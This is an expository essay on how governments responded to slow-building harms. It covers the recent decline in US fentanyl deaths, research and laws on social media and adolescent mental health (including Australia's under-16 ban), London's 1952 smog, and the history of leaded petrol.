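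Almost all of the fall in overdose deaths was in deaths involving fentanyl, which halved in about two years. Midgette and Reuter (2026) point out in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* that other overdose deaths have stayed at roughly 21,000 to 22,000 a year since 2018. Whatever caused the fall must therefore have changed the fentanyl on sale, how people took it, or who was taking it.

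In January 2026, Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter and four colleagues argued in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in Science, that fentanyl had become scarcer and weaker. Purity and seizures had both dropped, and drug users were complaining online. In a related analysis, *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, Vangelov and Reuter counted the word "drought" in 18 of 13,682 threads (about one in 760) on a Reddit forum about fentanyl before July 2023, and in 143 of 3,993 (about one in 28) afterwards. Deaths fell at about the same time in Canada, which has quite different drug policies.

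The Science paper suggests, less firmly, that Chinese controls on the chemicals used to make fentanyl caused the shortage. Critics doubt that China had done much by June 2023. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* adds that fentanyl could have become weaker without becoming scarcer, since dealers might be selling as many bags with less fentanyl in each. This matters for judging China's role, but weaker bags would save lives whether or not there was a shortage.

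Later data from the western states suggest that the strength of fentanyl affects the number of deaths. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine*, a CDC study by Tanz, O'Donnell and colleagues from December 2026, used drug tests from people in addiction treatment. In the West, the concentration of fentanyl fell by 59% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268%, to about 50% above its starting level, as powder replaced weaker counterfeit pills. Deaths began to rise again in several western states in late 2024, while in the rest of the country concentrations were lower than in early 2023. Patients in treatment are not typical users, but it would be odd for deaths to follow the strength of the drug so closely if strength hardly mattered.

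Naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, has been available without a prescription in the United States since 2023. If bystanders with naloxone were behind the fall in deaths, there should have been about as many overdoses as before, with fewer of them fatal. Instead, ambulance calls in which someone gave naloxone dropped by 25 to 30% between 2022 and 2025, and the share of those patients who had received it before the ambulance came rose only from about 16% to 20%. Midgette and Reuter infer that fewer people were overdosing. The data miss anyone whose friends revived them without calling an ambulance, so naloxone may have done more than these figures suggest. But Canada made it available without a prescription in 2016, and its deaths did not fall until about the same time as American ones.

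*Treatment.* Buprenorphine is a safer opioid that doctors use to treat addiction. Until January 2023 they needed a federal waiver to prescribe it. After Congress abolished the waiver, the number of prescribers rose from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000 a month, but the number of patients barely changed and admissions for opioid treatment did not rise.

The best evidence on what local programmes can do comes from a randomised trial reported in *Communities That HEAL Intervention and Mortality Including Polysubstance Overdose Deaths* (Freisthler, Chahine and colleagues, 2024). It covered 67 communities with 8.2 million adults in Kentucky, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio. In 34 of them, local coalitions used data on their area to choose measures such as naloxone distribution, treatment and safer prescribing, and carried out 615 of these measures. The other 33 communities carried on as usual and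 got the programme later.

Between July 2021 and June 2022, the communities with the programme had 8% fewer overdose deaths than the others, after adjustment for earlier differences. The 95% confidence interval runs from 22% fewer to 7% more, so the trial cannot show that the programme saved lives. Deaths from an opioid combined with a stimulant such as methamphetamine were 37% lower, which chance does not easily explain, though this was one of several secondary outcomes. The programme began in January 2020, and the pandemic and the spread of fentanyl probably hindered it. Still, even a 22% reduction, the most favourable end of the range, would be only about half the national fall.

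*A smaller population at risk.* Midgette and Reuter doubt that fentanyl has killed enough of its users to bring deaths down. It killed about 403,000 Americans between 2015 and 2023, roughly 70,000 of them in 2022. The official household survey found only 816,000 people who had used it in 2023. If that count were right, about one user in twelve was dying each year by then, and deaths would have to fall as the number of users shrank. But Midgette and Reuter think the survey misses most users, partly because many people take fentanyl in other drugs without knowing it. They also point to New York City, where fentanyl arrived early. If the people most at risk there had already died, deaths should have fallen, but they doubled from 1,497 in 2019 to 3,026 in 2022.

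The end of the pandemic may help explain the recent fall in overdose deaths. Deaths jumped in 2020, and by one estimate the pandemic and its restrictions could account for up to 49% of that year's increase. In Healio's *Yearly overdose deaths equal an entire Vietnam War despite receding pandemic-era spike* (2025), Mathew Kiang and Keith Humphreys, who later co-wrote the Science paper, suggested that deaths were only falling from the spike back to a long-term upward trend. According to Cato, a libertarian think tank, the epidemiologists Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal make a similar argument in a commentary and add that the pandemic may have brought forward deaths that would otherwise have come a few years later.

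A rough calculation shows how far this can go. Overdose deaths quadrupled between 1999 and 2018, from about 16,800 to 67,400. If they had kept growing at that pace, the number in year $t$ would be

$$D_t=16{,}800\times4^{(t-1999)/19}$$

which gives about 97,000 for 2023 and 112,000 for 2025. The true figure for 2025 was around 70,000, far below the curve, so a return to the old growth explains little of the fall. But deaths had already stopped rising in 2018. If the epidemic had levelled off at about 70,000 before the pandemic, then the country has simply returned to where it was. The choice between these baselines decides whether the fall looks like a break in the epidemic or the end of an interruption.

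Dasgupta's article, which summarises a white paper that Johns Hopkins University published in October 2026, warns against choosing one cause. Deaths peaked in eight states in 2020, in 17 in 2021 and in 20 more before mid-2023, so a single shock in the middle of 2023 cannot have started the decline everywhere. In all regions, however, the steepest falls came in 2024, after the shortage began. Most likely, deaths were already falling in many states as the pandemic receded and users grew more cautious, and weaker fentanyl then turned this into a steep national decline.

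Drug users did become more cautious, partly out of fear. Dealers increasingly added xylazine, a veterinary tranquilliser that causes severe wounds. In interviews, 46 of 52 people who had recently had an overdose reversed reported using less, changing how they took the drug, or quitting.

### How much of the fall was correction

Nobody can confidently trace most of this fall to a deliberate response, so most of it does not count as correction. The trial gives a rough ceiling for what American programmes of this kind might have achieved. If the 8% reduction in deaths it found was a real effect, and every community in the country had started the programme at the peak, the programme would have prevented about 9,000 deaths a year, roughly a fifth of the drop. Few places made a comparable effort, although most were expanding naloxone and treatment to some degree, and the trial measured only the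 extra effect of doing more.

Chinese controls on chemicals may have caused the shortage. If so, they were a much more effective response than anything Congress passed, but producers can still find other suppliers or switch to other synthetic opioids. The rebound in the West suggests that the market can recover quickly. The easing of the pandemic and the deaths of the people most at risk were not corrections.

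The response to prescription painkillers was arguably a correction. Prosecutors and regulators had put pressure on Purdue, and doctors prescribed fewer of the drugs after 2012. Between 2017 and 2018, the rate of deaths involving prescription opioids fell by 13.5%, according to the CDC's *Understanding the Epidemic*. Deaths from synthetic opioids rose by 10% in the same year.

The epidemic began in 1996, although overdoses had been rising slowly since at least 1979. It was recognized in 2011, when the CDC named it and tied it to prescribed painkillers. The first binding measure, a new label in 2001, came only five years after onset, a shorter lag than for the steel towns or the trade shock. The turning point came in 2023, 22 years after the label. The quick first measure did little because it was aimed at people who crushed tablets, while the company kept selling to everyone else. The epidemic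 therefore fits the fourth outcome, a response that fails or moves the harm, with some blocking by industry in the early years.

### Numbness and stigma

There were 69,973 deaths in 2025, almost as many as the 70,237 in 2017, when the government declared an emergency, yet in 2026 the figure was seen as good news. This may reflect a shifting baseline, but it is also reasonable to be pleased that deaths fell from 110,000. Declining public concern as the deaths continued would be better evidence of numbness, and the record up to 2020 mostly shows the opposite. States and local governments filed thousands of lawsuits, Congress legislated, and Purdue agreed to an $8.3 billion settlement in 2020. In experiments, too, repeated news of wrongdoing reduces people's condemnation only slightly.

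Stigma probably did more damage, particularly early on. In 2001 the FDA and Purdue described the problem as abuse, misuse and diversion, which made it a matter of criminals and addicts instead of patients and their doctors. In 2018 Purdue's lawyers were still blaming doctors who wrote improper prescriptions and people who obtained the drug illegally. The advisers who met in 2002 also worried about stigma, but they meant the stigma attached to prescribing opioids, and they were glad to see it fading.

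Until 2023, federal law also required doctors to get extra permission, and for many years extra training, to prescribe buprenorphine for addiction, but not to prescribe OxyContin for a bad back. The dangers of the two drugs don't easily explain this difference, since buprenorphine is less prone to misuse. Yet removing the requirement added few patients, and the trial in 67 communities reduced stigma without clearly reducing deaths. Stigma may matter most when a government is deciding who is responsible for a new harm, and much less twenty years later, when the drug market has changed.

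The racial makeup of opioid deaths has also changed. Early in the epidemic, White Americans had the highest death rates. Over the past decade, the opioid death rate rose by more than 700% among Black Americans and by 140% among White Americans, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. This change could have made the public less attentive, but death rates alone cannot show whether it did, and the largest declines between 2023 and 2024 were among Black people.

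Inattention is easier to document inside the government. In 2010, the federal government stopped collecting data on drugs from hospital emergency departments, and it later resumed in a much reduced form. A programme that interviewed people under arrest about drug markets ended in 2013. In 2017, the year of the emergency declaration, the Drug Enforcement Administration stopped giving outside researchers its detailed data on the price and purity of street drugs. Midgette and Reuter want all three restored. When fentanyl grew scarce in 2023, some of the best evidence available to researchers came from drug users' posts on Reddit.

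## Social media and young people

Researchers still disagree about whether social media makes young people ill and, if so, how much. By contrast, nobody disputes that opioids kill people, because the deaths appear on death certificates. Without some idea of the size of the harm from social media, it is hard to say whether governments responded too slowly or too soon.

The suspicion that social media harms young people's mental health started with two increases that happened together. According to the American Economic Association, the share of American adults using some form of social media rose from 5% in 2005 to 79% in 2019. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) notes that the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year grew by 83% between 2008 and 2018. The two increases alone can't show whether one caused the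 other, because those years also included a deep recession, and young people may have become more willing to admit to depression.

### Facebook's arrival at 775 colleges

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in batches before opening to the general public in September 2006. Braghieri and colleagues matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health. This let them compare changes in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes over the same months at colleges that did not yet have it. Alpert and colleagues used the same kind of comparison for states with and without triplicate prescription forms.

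Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. That is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%. A randomly chosen student with Facebook would have a worse score than a randomly chosen student without it about 52% of the time, so the effect is hard to see in any one person, but it adds up across millions. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook explains about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades, though they acknowledge that this relies on fairly strong assumptions.

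The effect was largest among students with the most reason to feel left out, such as those who lived off campus, came from poorer families or belonged to no fraternity or sorority. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about their classmates' drinking, but not about their use of other drugs, which fits what people posted at the time. Braghieri and colleagues conclude that the site made it easier for students to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

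In *thefacebook and mental health trends*, Eckles (2023), a statistician and former Facebook employee, admires the design but doubts the result. Facebook reached Harvard and other elite universities first and community colleges late. Students in the first group already had worse mental health before Facebook existed, and the gap was about as large as the effect that the economists report. Their method assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount at Duke as at a community college. Leaving out the first group lowers the estimate to 0.059 with a standard error of 0.040, which is compatible with no effect. Leaving out the last group also makes the result statistically insignificant.

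Braghieri and colleagues replied that the first group had used Facebook longest and included more students at risk, so dropping it would make the effect look too small. Their second test, which Eckles did not examine, compares students at the same college who had had Facebook for different lengths of time, so it does not depend on Harvard being similar to other colleges. Students with longer exposure again had worse mental health. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Facebook also had no feed of posts or general photo sharing at the time, and the people studied were mostly over 18.

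### Paying people to log off

Experiments avoid the problem of comparing colleges that differ, because researchers choose at random who gives up social media. The early experiments lasted between one and twelve weeks. In one, Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would accept $102 to deactivate it for a month. In all three experiments that Braghieri and colleagues review, people who cut back reported somewhat higher well-being.

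In 2025, Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues published a much larger test, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. About 35,000 Americans had agreed to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election, some for six weeks and the rest for one. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

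These effects are smaller than the one at the colleges, and they may still overstate the harm of social media, since participants knew that researchers were paying them to quit and might have guessed what answer was expected. On the other hand, results from adults who gave up Facebook for six weeks are a poor guide to the effects on a 13-year-old who has never known school without Instagram, and no experiment of this size has tested children.

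Most of the evidence on children comes from surveys. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, cite reviews of earlier reviews that found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health. In their own sample of 365 Australians with an average age of 12.8, whether a child had ever used social media accounted for about 3% of the differences in anxiety and 1% of the differences in depression. Children who started younger tended to have more symptoms. Bilston and colleagues think this supports delaying access, but their data come from a single point in time, so anxiety may have led some children to start earlier.

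Following the same children over time helps with that problem. Researchers at the University of Manchester tracked 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and reported in the *Journal of Public Health* that heavier use of social media did not predict more anxiety or depression a year later. This is good evidence against a large average effect of extra hours, but weaker evidence about the effect of what children see in those hours.

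Social media can harm individual young people whatever its average effect. The medical editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026) cites a study for the Australian government in which 96% of children aged 10 to 15 used social media. About 70% of them had seen harmful content, 14% had experienced grooming behaviour and more than half had experienced cyberbullying. Benefits are common too. *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health* describes a survey in Bradford, England, in which more than three quarters of adolescents used social media to connect with friends, while nearly half reported negative experiences.

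The evidence supports a small average effect on mood, with stronger evidence for young adults than for children, and serious harm to a minority. Whether this justifies a law depends partly on how much young people value the platforms, and the hours they spend on them seem an obvious measure of that.

### Why heavy use does not mean contentment

Economists usually measure a product's value by asking how much someone would need to be paid to go without it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American college students this question about TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake. They then asked about a situation in which everyone at the student's university, including the student, would deactivate the platform for four weeks.

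TikTok users wanted to be paid $59 on average to leave the platform on their own, and Instagram users wanted $47. But they would have paid $28 and $10, respectively, for everyone to leave together. A user could therefore want payment to leave and still be willing to pay for the platform to go away.

The two answers stop looking contradictory once there are three situations to compare. Let $V$ be the value to a student of being on TikTok while everyone else is, $O$ the value of being off it while everyone else is on, and $N$ the value of nobody being on it. The first answer gives $V-O=59$ and the second gives $N-V=28$. Adding them shows what it costs a student without TikTok that the others still have it:

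$$N-O=(V-O)+(N-V)=59+28=87$$

The $59 is therefore a poor measure of how much students enjoy TikTok. They value it at that amount only because being the one person without it is $87 worse for them than being on a campus where nobody has it. For Instagram, that gap is $57. Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* (2026) reports that when Bursztyn and colleagues asked students why they used a product they wished would disappear, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

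Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. The usual measure of consumer welfare is positive for both platforms but becomes negative once it includes the platforms' effects on non-users. Many young people were staying because their friends were, though someone who saw only the usage figures might reasonably think they had accepted social media and its harms. In the model by Scheffer and colleagues, people also keep doing things they would give up if others did, when the disadvantage of standing apart is large enough.

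The study has limits. The students were answering about four weeks without TikTok, which is a smaller change than abolishing it. They may also have expected to keep in touch on another platform. The figures are averages, and some students did want TikTok to exist.

The trap also makes the experiments in the previous section harder to interpret. Paying one person to quit moves that person from $V$ to $O$, where they miss whatever their friends are doing online. It doesn't show what would happen at $N$, where everyone has left, and the benefit there could be larger than the 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations that Allcott and colleagues measured. This may be one reason why the college study, where whole campuses gained Facebook at once, found a larger effect.

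A trap like this is a decent argument for a common rule, because nobody can escape it alone. Parents face the same trap. Before Australia's age limit took effect, 22.6% of parents there said they felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed, despite their own concerns.

### From a leak to a law

Most American teenagers were already on social media by about 2012, when the Pew Research Center found that 81% of teenage internet users used it. For years, the companies set the main age limit. Most required users to be at least 13 but accepted whatever age they gave.

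In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal research from Facebook, Instagram's owner, that former employee Frances Haugen had leaked. According to one slide, Instagram worsened body image issues for one in three teenage girls. Facebook fairly objected that the figure applied only to girls who already had such issues, but the finding was still worrying. Senators held hearings that autumn.

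In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory warning that social media could not yet be considered sufficiently safe for children. It cited the Facebook study by Braghieri and colleagues. An advisory has no legal force, and Congress did not follow it with a law. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill requiring platforms to protect minors from certain harms, but the House never voted on it.

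American states tried to regulate social media on their own. In March 2023, Utah passed the first law requiring parental consent for minors' accounts, then replaced it a year later, before it had taken effect. A federal judge blocked the replacement on free speech grounds.

Australia moved faster, passing the Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act on 29 November 2024. On 10 December 2025 it became the first country to enforce a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. Ten platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep children under 16 from holding accounts: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The law penalises companies but not children or their parents. It restricts only accounts, so children can still watch YouTube without logging in.

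### The first three months in Australia

The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, is running a two-year evaluation with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. In November and December 2025 it surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each. Researchers will survey them again several times up to late 2027, and will also use interviews, smartphone tracking data and administrative records. The first results, in eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), come from 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered both the first survey and a shorter one in March and April 2026.

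| | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Thought most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Thought children without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parent unaware of the child's use (among users) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

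Account ownership fell by about ten percentage points, or a fifth, but the great majority of children kept using the platforms. About three in five said they were on social media at least daily, the same as before. Some restricted platforms gained users, including Reddit, which rose from 6.1% to 9.4%. Pinterest, which the regulator had not listed as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%.

Most children who kept their accounts did not need to do anything clever. Asked why they still had one, 50.2% said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% that their account listed them as 16 or older, and 18.2% that the age check had got their age wrong. Only 7.4% had used a VPN, which disguises where a user is. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a March compliance update from the regulator eSafety, had already described platforms that let under-16s repeat the same age check until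 they passed.

The regulator, eSafety, found no change in children's sleep quality, self-esteem, well-being or psychological distress, but says it is too early to judge. A change was unlikely within three months, when most children still had the social media accounts the law was meant to take away. Two thirds of children said the law had had no impact on them.

The share of children who thought most others their age use social media fell by 11 points, while actual use fell by about four. If the collective trap works as Bursztyn and colleagues describe, the change in beliefs could matter more in the long run than the closed accounts, because fear of missing out depends on what children think others are doing. One child told the researchers they felt less left out because more of their friends no longer had social media. But months of news coverage may have caused the change in beliefs, and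 it could reverse when children notice that their classmates are still on TikTok.

A simple before-and-after comparison may also understate the law's effect, because children use more social media as they get older and these children had aged by several months. A smaller independent study helps because it included teenagers over 16, whom the law does not cover. Researchers surveyed 408 Australians aged 12 to 17 just before the law and three months after it, according to a June 2026 summary by BMJ Group. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 but rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. If the younger group's use would otherwise have risen by the same 9 points, the law lowered it by 18 points, twice the measured fall.

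That relies too heavily on subgroups of a small sample, mostly from one state. Daily use among 12- and 13-year-olds did not change, and the researchers found little evidence of an immediate reduction. Over 85% of the under-16s in their study were still using restricted platforms.

### Closed accounts and open cases

The Australian government prefers to cite the number of accounts that platforms have closed, which had reached 5 million by July 2026, or more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15. This measures the platforms' activity rather than how many children have stopped using social media, because a child may have several accounts, may have abandoned some of them years ago, and may open another the next day. In the evaluation, 8.5% of the children who still had an account said they had opened a new one after a closure.

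In March the regulator, eSafety, flagged compliance issues at Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube (*Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*). To win a fine in court, eSafety must do more than show that a child has an account. It must show what steps each company could have taken, what they would have cost and how well they would have worked. In June the government announced that it would double the maximum fine from A$49.5 million and let eSafety demand documents from app stores and age-check suppliers as well as from the platforms, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026).

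By October, the communications minister said the regulator was using stronger powers to prepare a Federal Court case over all five services. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Social media ban* that no case had yet begun. The companies say they are complying. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it had removed more than 750,000 accounts it judged to belong to under-16s. It argued that phone operating systems or app stores should check ages once for every app. The suggestion has some merit, although it would also move the burden from Meta to Apple and Google.

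Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney group, are challenging the law, arguing that it infringes the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. The High Court heard the case in November 2026. Associated Press' *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026) reported that a verdict was expected to take months and that the government admits the ban has been less effective than it had hoped.

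On 25 November 2026, Australia's parliament approved a broader law, the Digital Duty of Care, which requires online services, including games and AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable harm before it happens. Companies that break it face fines of up to 5% of their global revenue. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the opposition leader called the law "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it, and that the US ambassador warned it would push platforms to censor lawful speech.

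Other governments acted without waiting for the evaluation. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for age limits. By June 2026, according to The Conversation's *Is Australia's social media ban for under 16s working?* (2026), Britain had announced a ban for 2027, and France, Malaysia, Indonesia and Greece were pursuing similar ones. The European Union and Britain had already passed general online safety laws in 2022 and 2023, and Australia's duty of care is partly modelled on them.

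In the United States, pressure on social media companies has come mostly through the courts. More than 40 states sued Meta in 2023 over features that they said hooked children. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in how they designed their products and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used them since childhood. The companies disputed both verdicts. Families have brought similar suits over AI chatbots. Verdicts like these can make a design too expensive to keep, but the Los Angeles jury decided whether the products had harmed one person, which is not the question Braghieri and Eckles disagree about.

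### A response before a reduction

If social media harms young people's mental health, about 2012 is a reasonable onset date, because by then most American teenagers were using it and their rate of depression had begun to climb. The best date for recognition is 2023, when the Surgeon General issued an advisory, though it was hedged. Australia's 2024 law was the first binding measure aimed directly at the harm, which gives a response lag of 12 years, close to the 11 years for the steel towns. Counting the European Union's 2022 law, which includes rules to protect minors, would shorten the lag to ten years.

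Once the warning was official, governments moved quickly, and arguably ahead of the evidence. The Bradford researchers expected this, given how hard it is to study causes and how much the public wants rules. In a 2024 survey they cite, 72% of British adults supported a social media ban for under-16s. Officials did nothing for decades after receiving reports of harm from asbestos, whereas Australia passed its social media law while the size of the harm was still in dispute. It then funded a careful study of whether the law worked, which is a better way to handle uncertainty than waiting until the evidence is settled.

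People do not seem to be getting used to these harms. Around two thirds of Australian parents supported the age limit both before it began and three months later, and many users would rather the platforms did not exist. In the United States, the response has mostly been blocked, as a bill passed the Senate but died, and judges have stopped state laws. Australia has enforced its age limit weakly, and nobody has yet measured a reduction in harm. For now, Australia's limit fits the fourth outcome, a measure that fails or moves the harm elsewhere, but it could become a correction if the courts force platforms to check ages properly.

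In the US government's household survey, the share of 12- to 17-year-olds with a major depressive episode in the past year fell from 20.8% in 2021 to 15.4% in 2024. There was no national law restricting teenagers' social media use, and most still used it every day. The fall may only be the end of a pandemic spike, since the 2019 rate was about 15.7%, although changes in the survey's methods make the 2019 and 2024 figures hard to compare. Still, it shows that teenage depression can fall a good deal while social media use stays high. If Australian teenagers are happier in 2027, the evaluators will have to work out how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

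## Coal smoke, leaded petrol and the ozone layer

Governments have curbed some slow harms, though usually late. Londoners complained about coal smoke for more than 600 years before Parliament regulated the fires in their homes. American refiners added lead to petrol for half a century after the additive had killed workers who made it. But governments acted to protect the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light, before most of the damage had happened.

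### Six centuries of London smoke

In the early 1300s Edward I banned coal from London's kilns. The ban had little lasting effect because firewood was getting scarce and coal was cheap. In 1661 the diarist John Evelyn proposed moving the smokiest trades out of the city, but his plan was never carried out.

Parliament passed laws against smoke, from the local acts of the 1840s to the national act of 1926. Stephen Mosley, writing for History & Policy, a network of historians, finds fundamental flaws in all of them. One was an ambiguous clause about using the "best practicable means" to prevent smoke, which gave factory owners an easy defence. The laws also did not cover private houses. In the early 1950s home fires burned less than a fifth of Britain's coal but produced nearly half its smoke, and they released it at roof height, low enough for people to breathe it.

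Davies describes in *Breathing Clean Air* how public attention slowly shifted from factory chimneys to "the Englishman's fireside". Ministers had good reason to avoid the subject, because a law on home fires would tell millions of voters how to heat their living rooms, and many had no other way to heat them.

Londoners were also used to thick fogs, which they called "pea-soupers". Fogs in the winters of 1873, 1880 and 1892 each brought hundreds of extra deaths, but none led to a law on home fires. Of all the cases, this is about the closest to habituation, because most people treated the fog as part of living in London, although campaigners never stopped objecting.

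On Friday 5 December 1952, cold, still air settled over London and trapped the coal smoke. According to Smithsonian magazine, the early headlines were calm, but by the second day traffic had slowed to walking pace. National Geographic reports that the government assumed it was an ordinary London smog and did little. When the smog lifted on 9 December, undertakers were running out of coffins and florists were running out of flowers. In the week ending 13 December, 4,703 people died in Greater London, compared with 1,852 in the same week of 1951.

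Government reports put the death toll of the 1952 London smog at about 4,000. Deaths stayed high until the following spring, but officials blamed influenza for the later ones. Bell, Davis and Fletcher (2004) tested that explanation in *A retrospective assessment of mortality from the London smog episode of 1952* by estimating flu deaths in several ways, partly with data from a vaccine trial. For flu to account for most of the later deaths, it would have had to be about twice as deadly as usual and four times as common as a doctor's practice recorded that winter. Most of the extra deaths were therefore probably due to the smog, which brings the total to around 12,000.

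Ministers were slow to act after the smog. In a confidential memorandum in 1953, the housing minister, Harold Macmillan, told colleagues that they could not do very much but could "seem to be very busy". According to HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, the government was reluctant to act because of the cost. In July 1953 it appointed Sir Hugh Beaver, an engineer, to chair a committee. Beaver reported in November 1954. His main proposal was a single law covering homes as well as factories, which campaigners had wanted for almost a century. A Conservative backbencher, Gerald Nabarro, then introduced a bill and withdrew it only when the government promised to introduce one. The Clean Air Act became law in July 1956.

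The 1952 smog led to reform where the 1880 smog had not, partly because it killed more people and probably also because of the form the evidence took. Smoke had been shortening lives every winter, but people could not see this in any single week. The 1952 smog concentrated thousands of deaths into a few days, and the jump in the death registers was obvious without statistics. This fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that people take a yes-or-no record more seriously than a curve.

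Better alternatives had also become available. By 1952 a household could burn smokeless fuel or switch to gas or electricity, and Manchester and Coventry had already set up smokeless zones. The Act let other councils do the same and paid householders 70% of the cost of converting their fireplaces, which even a determined Parliament would have struggled to offer in 1880.

The Act's share of the credit is less clear. Fogs in central London had been getting rarer since the 1890s, so the air was already improving when the smog struck. Another smog killed hundreds of people in December 1962, before most smokeless zones were in place. The Act sped up the decline of open coal fires, but people were giving them up anyway because gas and electric heaters were less work.

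Taller chimneys at power stations also moved part of the harm elsewhere. They cleared the air nearby but sent sulphur across the North Sea, where it acidified lakes in Norway and Sweden. The European Environment Agency described this in its 2001 volume on early warnings.

### Lead in petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engine knock, the uneven burning of fuel that wasted power and damaged engines. Ethanol also stopped knock, but anyone could make it. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and in 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive.

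In October 1924, five men at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died after hallucinations and convulsions, and dozens more fell ill. Workers had also died at the two other plants that made the lead additive. Doctors warned of the danger to the public that same year, according to NDTV's *Leaded Petrol Use Eradicated Globally, Will Prevent 1.2 Million Premature Deaths* (2021). The company suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General held a hearing in May 1925.

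An Ethyl executive told the hearing that the additive was an "apparent gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and one of its main opponents, had warned that spring that lead poisoning would come on "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government recognised the danger. The government acted about fifty years after his warning.

The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which had about seven months to study leaded petrol. It examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, found no clear poisoning from the fuel and concluded that there were no good grounds for a ban. The committee warned that longer use might lead to different findings and asked for further publicly funded studies, but Congress did not fund them. Sales resumed in 1926. The response to the factory deaths made the factories safer but did not reduce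 the amount of lead that reached everybody else.

For the next forty years, most research on the subject came from the laboratory of Robert Kehoe, a doctor in Cincinnati who also worked for Ethyl. Kehoe argued that lead occurs naturally in the body, that people excrete what they take in, and that it does no harm below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. He also said critics should have to show actual poisoning before anyone restricted the fuel. In 1959 the Public Health Service agreed to let refiners add more lead.

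Kehoe argued that some lead in the body was natural, partly because he had found it in farmers in a remote Mexican village who had no cars. But the villagers ate from pottery with a lead glaze. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had needed a lead-free laboratory to measure the age of the earth, calculated that the typical American carried about 100 times the natural amount. Doctors had been calling a lead level normal because everyone they tested had it. This is Pauly's shifting baseline, except that a company was paying for much of the research that set the baseline.

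Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, studied children with no obvious symptoms of lead poisoning. Blood tests mostly show exposure from the past few weeks, but lead builds up in teeth, so he collected baby teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren near Boston to measure their past exposure. In 1979 he and his colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 58 children with high lead in their teeth scored about four points lower on an IQ test than 100 children with low lead, after adjusting for differences between the families. Teachers, who did not know the children's lead levels, also rated those with more lead as more distractible.

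Two psychologists who had testified for lead companies accused Needleman of misconduct in 1991. The investigations found errors in the work but no misconduct. Later studies also support him. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined seven studies that had followed 1,333 children from infancy or early childhood. Their estimate of the IQ lost when a child's blood lead rises from $b_0$ to $b_1$ is

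$$L=2.7\,\ln\frac{b_1}{b_0}$$

By this formula, a rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre lowers IQ by about 3.9 points, and the much larger rise from 10 to 30 lowers it by only another 3.0. The first few micrograms do the most damage, so the level Kehoe considered safe was far from safe.

A loss of four IQ points is too small for a parent or teacher to notice in one child, but it matters more across a country. If IQ has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% of people score below 70. Lowering the average by four points raises this to about 4.2%.

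The American phase-down began before Needleman's study, partly to protect catalytic converters. Carmakers had chosen these to meet the exhaust limits that followed the Clean Air Act of 1970, but lead ruins them by coating the catalyst. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and now needed unleaded petrol, so the industry was no longer united. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required most filling stations to offer unleaded petrol from July 1974. In December 1973 it also ordered refiners to cut the lead in other petrol, this time to protect health. Ethyl sued and lost in 1976, when a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of harm.

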